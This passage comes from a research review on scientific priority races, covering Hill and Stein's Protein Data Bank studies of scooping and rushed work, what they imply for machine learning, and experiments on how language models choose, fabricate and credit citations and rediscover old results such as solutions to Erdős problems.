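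These figures describe how two teams shared the credit for nearly the same structure. They can't show whether other biologists would have used that structure more or less if the other team had come first.

The study also covers teams that had collected X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival released one. These teams took about 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after depositing. They were more likely to add further structures, to write about what the protein does, and to use a technique that builds on a similar known structure, such as the winner's. Losing the race pushed some scientists to extend the result instead of repeating it. But teams that gave up at this stage left no deposit, so we can't tell how many gave up.

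### Effects on careers

Scientists who lost a race were about 6% less likely than winners to deposit another structure in the next five years. They published about as many papers as the winners, but their later papers got 20% fewer citations. The drop was 34% for scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less and 16% for more experienced ones. Over ten years the effects were smaller and too uncertain to interpret.

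Losing one race is estimated to reduce citations to all of a scientist's later work by about as much as it reduces citations to the scooped paper, which is surprising. Some lasting effect is plausible, because a paper in *Science* can help someone get a job or a grant. But small differences in ability or resources between winners and losers would also affect their later work, so this estimate is less reliable than the one for the paper itself.

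### Famous teams and unknown ones

Hill and Stein also divided the teams into better-known and lesser-known halves, according to how many citations their records and institutions predicted. The citations were split as follows:

| Result of the race | Winner's share | Loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| Two similarly well-known teams | 55% | 45% |
| Better-known team beats lesser-known team | 65% | 35% |
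| Lesser-known team beats better-known team | 46% | 54% |

When a lesser-known team raced a better-known one, it got 46% of the citations if it won and 35% if it lost, a difference of 11 percentage points. Reputation made a larger difference, since a better-known winner in these races got 19 points more than a lesser-known winner.

This is the Matthew effect at the level of single papers, for which Merton had only indirect evidence. It also fits Rubin and Schneider's simulation, in which well-connected scientists had an advantage. However, fame may not explain the whole effect, because luck helped decide which team finished first but not which was better known. Better-known teams produced structures of about the same quality, but they may have written clearer papers or added more useful experiments.

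### What scientists fear

In 2019, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The 822 who replied estimated, on average, a 27% chance of being scooped before publication. The actual rate in the archive was 3%, or 8% for the projects most like the imaginary one. They also expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner's, almost three times the measured penalty.

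In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill says of these scientists, "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not". Only 9% of the people contacted replied, and those who worry most about rivals may have been the most eager to reply. Some respondents may also have been thinking of rivals whose work overlapped with theirs in ways the archive doesn't record. Still, the gap is large, and scientists have to base their decisions on the penalty they expect.

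### Why promising projects may be rushed

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, asked whether competition lowers the quality of research. In their model, a scientist who has started a project chooses how long to work on it before publishing. More time improves the result but gives a rival more chance to publish first. The scientist picks the time $m$ that maximizes

$$e^{-rm}\,P\,Q(m)\,\big[\pi\,\theta_1 + (1-\pi)\,\theta_2\big]$$

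Here $P$ is the project's potential, meaning its value if done perfectly, and $Q(m)$ is the quality achieved, from 0 to 1. $\pi$ is the chance of finishing first, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the rewards for first and second place as a share of the project's value. The first factor makes later rewards worth less.

For example, suppose a perfect paper would get 100 citations. Publishing now would achieve a quality of 0.8, and waiting three months would raise it to 0.9. If there is a rival, the scientist has a 70% chance of being first by publishing now and a 40% chance after waiting. Ignoring the discount for time, the expected citations are:

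| Situation | Publish now | Wait three months |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 80 | 90 |
| Rival, and second place costs 21% of citations | 75 | 79 |
| Rival, and second place costs 59% of citations | 66 | 58 |

Given the penalty measured in the archive, the scientist should wait even if a rival certainly exists, but given the larger penalty that biologists expect, the scientist should publish now. An exaggerated fear of being scooped could therefore lower the quality of the work even where the real penalty wouldn't.

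A project's potential $P$ multiplies the value of both choices by the same amount, so it gives the scientist no direct reason to hurry. But promising projects attract more rivals, and in the example with the 59% penalty, rushing is worthwhile only if the chance of a rival is above about 56%. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush the most promising projects most and do their worst work on them.

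To test this, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would attract from facts that scientists knew in advance, such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They combined three measures of quality:

- Resolution measures how fine the detail in the X-ray data is.
- R-free measures how well the proposed structure fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientists set aside while building it.
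- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's chain bends at an implausible angle.

The PDB calculates or checks all three quality measures, so authors can't inflate them. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, where the rate was around 6%. Scientists also finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

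### Teams with less reason to hurry

Important proteins may be harder to solve, which could also explain the effect. But adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the effect by only about a tenth. A better check compares ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups. These publicly funded groups try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to care about priority.

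For the least promising proteins, the two kinds of team produced structures of similar quality. Quality fell for both as the proteins' potential rose, but it fell faster in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate lowered the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by about four months.

This estimate is more convincing than the original 0.7 because it removes difficulties that affect both groups equally. But the structural genomics groups worked on smaller and simpler proteins, so they may not have faced the same difficulties as the other scientists. They also finished more than a year faster on average, partly because they often didn't write a paper, so work can evidently be both fast and good when the organization suits it.

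A survey experiment supports the idea that competition makes scientists work faster. Hill and Stein told some structural biologists that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was very likely. Those told a rival was unlikely expected to take 17 months to finish a project, while the others expected to take 11. The second group's planned quality checks were only 3.4% lower on a simple index. Researchers in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, mostly gave similar answers. The survey didn't cover computer science, and people may not do what they say they would.

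### The price of doing it again

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but improving a structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming a price of about $120,000 per structure. Other price assumptions widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

The high estimates include repeats that didn't improve quality. Even the low estimates assume that scientists wouldn't have repeated the work without the earlier rush, although better equipment would surely have led to some new versions anyway. The figures are best read as an order of magnitude. Improvements were also slow to arrive, with the first taking an average of 3.1 years to appear.

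Structural biologists once had a custom that prevented some of this waste. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone, much as some mathematicians avoid a problem that a colleague's student is working on. The custom broke down as the field grew. Some journals, including *PLOS Biology*, now try to reduce the pressure by considering papers that were recently scooped.

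### Would machine learning look the same?

Machine learning researchers often circulate papers before publication, whereas 80% of structural biologists surveyed for *Scooped!* said they rarely or never did. Nearly three-quarters of the citation penalty in biology came through which journals published the papers, so conference rules that excuse concurrent work should reduce the penalty for coming second. But a popular social media account may share only the first preprint before any conference has reviewed either, and the second could then lose more than 21% of its citations.

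Machine learning also moves faster. The scooped structures came out on average about four months after the winners', which is longer than any of the conferences' concurrency windows. A machine learning team that late would have to treat the rival's paper as prior work at most venues. But the main conferences' deadlines are only about four months apart, so a rejected team can soon try again.

Rushed work may be cheaper to fix in machine learning. If the authors release their code, another group can often repeat a small experiment with better comparisons for far less than $120,000. This doesn't help with a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

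The prediction that researchers rush promising projects requires them to agree in advance on which projects are promising. They often agree when a project targets a popular benchmark, so we should expect some rushing there. There was no such agreement about double descent in 1989 or predictability maximization in 1992, and those ideas suffered from a lack of interest rather than from competitors rushing to publish.

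It is also harder to tell when two machine learning papers contain the same result. Two versions of a machine learning idea can differ in ways that determine which one people use, as Highway networks and ResNet did. Two teams that solve the same protein should find nearly the same shape, so the second team has much less room to improve on the first.

Software that compares texts wouldn't solve this problem. *More of the same?* (2026) compared papers in eight fields, including machine learning, with papers from the previous five years, and found that more and more of them resemble that earlier work. Software with a fixed similarity threshold would therefore flag more "races" each year, even if teams weren't duplicating each other's discoveries more often.

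Researchers have also used citation data to look for simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) looks for papers whose later citations place them unusually close together, and found 18,417 candidates. In a manual check of 80 highly cited candidates, 64 were simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of these the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, which leaves 34 independent discoveries.

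*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) applied this approach to papers from the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2025. Filtering reduced 483,809 pairs to 162 candidates, of which only four were on the same topic. The paper concludes that simultaneous discoveries are much rarer in AI than in physics. That may be true of well-known papers at one conference, but a method based on later citations tends to miss rediscoveries that hardly anyone cites or that a different community cites under another name. The study also doesn't measure what the second team loses.

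Measuring that loss would require a record of finished but unpublished work, and machine learning has no equivalent of the PDB's secret deposits. The closest is probably OpenReview, which keeps rejected ICLR submissions. Researchers could look there for teams that submitted the same idea by the same deadline, exclude those that could have seen each other's preprints, and compare the citations of the team that posted first with those of the team that posted second. This would still miss teams that saw a rival's preprint and gave up before submitting.

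## Controlled experiments: how language models choose which papers to cite

Researchers now ask language models what to read and cite. If a model leaves out an older paper, the person asking may never learn of it, so models' choices can affect who gets credit and which ideas people build on. In an experiment, researchers can hide how well known a paper is and see whether a model still picks it.

### Ten citations from thirty papers

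Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment of this kind, reported in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded obscure papers and classics. For each of 120 prompts, they drew 30 of the papers at random and asked a model to write a short review or position piece that cited at most ten of them. The model saw the real titles and abstracts with invented authors and randomly reassigned years, but no venues or citation counts.

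The limit of ten citations forced the models to choose among the papers. In trial runs without it, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable preference.

Alemohammad and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared each with random choice from the same panels. They measured concentration as the share of citations that went to the twelve most cited papers. Under random choice, these papers get 15.6%, more than the tenth they would get if citations were spread evenly, because some papers always get more citations by chance. The models gave them between 23.3% and 30.2%.

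They also counted the papers that each model never cited. A given paper has a one in four chance of appearing in a panel, and random choice would then cite it about a third of the time. Its chance of a citation from any one prompt is therefore about 1/12, and its chance of getting none from 120 prompts is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{12}\right)^{120} \approx 0.00003$$

Random choice would almost never leave out even one of the 120 papers. The models each left out between 2 and 20.

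The models' preferences were also largely similar, with an average correlation of 0.65 between pairs of models. The correlation was only somewhat lower for models from different companies than for models from the same one. Combining all eleven models with equal weight removed only 28% of the excess concentration. Using a second company's model is therefore a weak safeguard against missing papers that the first one left out.

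### Would experts make the same choices?

The models might agree simply because some papers are more relevant than others. To check this, Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the prompts to eight experts, with the same panels and the same limit:

| Who chose | Share of citations to the twelve most cited papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.7% | 1.6 on average |
| Experts, pooled | 18.9% | 2 |
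| Models | 24.5% to 31.9% | 8 to 26 |

The experts only had to pick papers, while the models also had to write about them. But when the models only picked papers, their choices were about as concentrated as before.

One expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so this is mostly a comparison with one person. The experts' choices also looked random, which is odd. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any shared preference among the experts was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's. The experts may have thought that most of the papers would do equally well in a generic review, or they may not have thought very hard because they weren't writing a real paper. The models were clearly more consistent than these experts, but that doesn't mean the models chose worse papers.

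### What the models preferred

The models favoured papers on core methods and theory over applied ones. For example, they tended to choose "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" and avoid a paper on detecting objects in 3D.

Further tests on GPT-5 mini suggest that this preference depends on a paper's content. The model's choices hardly changed when other models paraphrased every title and abstract. When Alemohammad and colleagues moved each abstract to a different invented author and year, the preference moved with the abstract. But a model could still recognize a famous method from a paraphrase and remember how often people cite it, so we can't tell whether the models prefer a certain kind of research or have absorbed researchers' citation habits.

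If the paraphrasing result holds more widely, new wording alone won't stop a model from choosing an old paper it is shown, but the experiment didn't test this for rediscoveries. A useful test would put the 1992 paper on predictability maximization and a recent JEPA paper in the same panel, hide their dates and authors, and ask models to review methods that predict representations, with room to cite only one of the two.

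### Twelve rounds without a feedback loop

Every paper was equally likely to appear in a panel, and being cited did not make a paper more likely to appear again. The concentration of citations must therefore come from how the models chose among the papers they saw, not from differences in exposure, which normally contribute to the Matthew effect. Search tools that rank papers by citations would presumably add a feedback loop.

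Alemohammad and colleagues then simulated a literature that fills up with the models' own writing. They left out Anthropic's models, which couldn't keep to the citation limit. After each round, they added the 120 new texts to the collection and drew the next panels from the whole collection. By the twelfth round, only one paper in twelve was real.

When shown a real paper, the other eight models cited it 33% of the time in the first round and 63% in the last. But real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%, because the final panels contained only 2.4 real papers on average. Citing 63% of those accounts for about 1.5 of the ten available citations.

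This rise can happen without any change in a model's preference, because a model that favours real papers will cite each one more often when it competes with fewer other real papers. Alemohammad and colleagues confirmed this by comparing panels within the same round. In the most sensitive model, each additional real paper in a panel lowered the others' chances of being cited by about three percentage points. Reduced competition probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the models also cited later generations of model-written papers less often than the earliest ones.

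### Famous papers and faulty references

People often ask a model for references without giving it a list to choose from. *Citing Less Critically* describes a 2025 study in which Algaba and colleagues found that models' suggestions broadly follow human citation patterns but favour highly cited papers even more than people do.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, March 2026), an audit of ten models, also found that they favor highly cited papers. Naser asked the models for references in four fields, including language processing and structural engineering. The references he could confirm had a median citation count of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, while the medians for the fields were between 50 and 100. This comparison exaggerates the models' bias, since people also cite famous papers more than typical ones.

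*Citing Less Critically* compared models' citations with those of the original authors. It removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 natural language processing papers from 2025 and had six models fill the gaps using the surrounding text. In the most extreme case, the papers a model cited to support a claim had about 4.5 times as many citations as those the authors had chosen. The gap was much smaller for critical citations, where two models chose less-cited papers than the authors did.

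The models were also less likely to dispute earlier work or contrast it with the new work, doing so in 11% to 17% of citations, compared with about 19% for the authors. When the authors had written a contrasting sentence, the models kept the contrast only 35% to 51% of the time. This matters for priority because authors often use such sentences to explain what they added to a predecessor's idea. A draft that replaces the contrast with praise still cites the predecessor but makes it harder to see who contributed what.

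The models spread credit more widely in one respect. Human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models cited these people in less than 2%. However, *Citing Less Critically* could trace these links for only about a quarter of the authors' citations. Such personal ties determine who gets credit in Rubin and Schneider's simulation.

The six models cited older work than the papers' authors did, but *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) reports that Algaba and colleagues found a preference for recent work. The six models' training data ended before any of the 1,746 papers came out, so they couldn't have known the newest references. That can't fully explain the gap, which remained among works they could have known.

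References that a model produces from memory are also unreliable. Among the 69,557 references that Naser collected, the share without a close enough match in any database ranged from 11.4% for the best model to 56.8% for the worst. Of the unmatched references, about 58% were probably real papers with some wrong details, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, manually checked 100 references generated by GPT-4.1. Fifteen were correct, 68 described real papers with some details wrong, and 17 described papers that didn't exist. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, and the model reproduced references to papers with more than about 1,200 citations almost word for word. It was particularly bad at publication years, which is a serious weakness when it is used to work out who was first.

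Naser suggests keeping only references given by several models. About 96% of the titles given by three or more models were real, compared with 17% of those given by only one. But this check would also discard a real, obscure paper given by only one model, so it worsens the bias towards famous work.

None of the ten models gave a formal reference when Naser asked the same questions without requesting references. Someone who picks up an idea from a model may therefore have no sign that it came from a particular paper.

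These three studies mostly tested models without web access. Search should prevent many invented references, but it may not change how models write about the papers they find. Live search made GPT-5.1's citations hardly any more critical.

### Gender and country

He tested whether models favour authors of one gender. Four models chose the most relevant references for 660 articles from lists of real abstracts with invented male or female author names. GPT-4o picked papers with male names disproportionately often whenever a list had unequal numbers of male and female names. The other three models had no consistent preference for either gender, though most favoured papers with male names when those were the majority and the list was long. No model showed a detectable bias when the numbers were equal.

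He also describes earlier research that found weaker gender and country biases in models' recommendations than in human citations. Both findings can be correct, because a model may more often recommend the paper with a male name when two papers are otherwise identical and still recommend more women than human authors cite.

The evidence about countries is harder to reconcile. Naser cites an analysis in which more than 80% of references were fabricated when the prompt mentioned a lower-income country. If the cited papers don't exist, a model might give researchers little credit even if it names authors from many countries.

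### Old ideas in AI-written research

A model can also present somebody else's idea as new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for this in 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 proposals for the study, and the other 14 were examples that two earlier projects had published to show what AI could do.

The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including unconfirmed cases, the figure was 36%. None of the documents credited their sources.

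One proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", followed a 2023 paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Similar renaming hid the trapezoidal rule in Tai's paper. The renaming in this proposal fooled expert reviewers in the earlier project, who were judging novelty rather than searching for a source.

Gupta and Pruthi call these cases plagiarism. The experts considered only papers that were public before the model's training ended, so the model may have learned the ideas from them, and the cases aren't clear examples of rediscovery. The rate also needs some caution because the experts were told to presume copying, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered a score by two points or more. The study had no comparison group of human proposals, although people also overlook earlier work. The models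 date from 2024, so current ones may do better or worse.

Software often failed to find the sources of copied proposals. When Gupta and Pruthi gave two models a deliberately copied proposal along with the original paper, each identified the match about 89% of the time. When the models had to search for the original, they found it 51% and 69% of the time. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies they tested.

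A newer check did much better, but on an easier task. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 95 recent papers as 380 proposals that looked new. Their system breaks each proposal into separate claims and compares them with claims from earlier work. It caught 97% of these proposals and rejected only 1.5% of a set of new ideas. But the researchers always gave the system the original paper in a set of at most 20, so the test left out the search step, which had caused most of the earlier problems.

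Liu and colleagues also found that models can anticipate human work. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 ideas from 30 recent papers. Another model judged that 407 of them, or 14%, contained a contribution that was missing from the earlier literature supplied but appeared in papers published after Sonnet's training ended. These ideas are better candidates for independent discovery, though all 30 papers were on topics where many people were looking for the next step. Existing checks that rejected the most old ideas also tended to reject the most of these ideas.

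### Can models find forgotten work?

Models can also find papers that people have overlooked. The best evidence involves a website that lists the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems and their known solutions. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

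Some of these solutions would have been hard to find with an ordinary search. One was a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Another followed from a more general theorem in a paper that used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. GPT-5 also explained why the theorem applied.

The same model could also fail to name a source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it gave them a correct and elegant proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had already published the same proof. When they asked in a new conversation what was known about the question, a version of GPT-5 cited Alon's paper. A researcher who gets a result from a model should ask separately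 whether anyone has already published it.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts up to June 2026 from a public list of AI work on Erdős problems. People later found comparable earlier work for 24 problems that AI had solved with little human help, but found none for another 57. About 30% of these solutions therefore overlapped with earlier work, and the true share may be higher because searches miss some of it. In a separate project, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia went through 700 problems listed as open and settled 13, at least eight of which already had solutions in the literature.

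Some of the earlier solutions were in unlikely places. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one problem that GPT-5.2 Pro solved had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that a volunteer who had often found earlier solutions searched for one to that problem and found nothing. Mathematicians have begun posting their models' failed searches on the website so that others can see which problems are more likely to be open.

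Erdős problems suit this kind of search unusually well because it is easier to tell whether an old result matches than in machine learning. The website also gave people a reason to look. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that mathematicians had forgotten many of the problems AI solved until the site made them popular, and that many had straightforward solutions, with exceptions such as the unit distance conjecture. Finding an old solution corrects the credit and saves others from repeating the work, but none of these sources reports that mathematicians built on the recovered papers.
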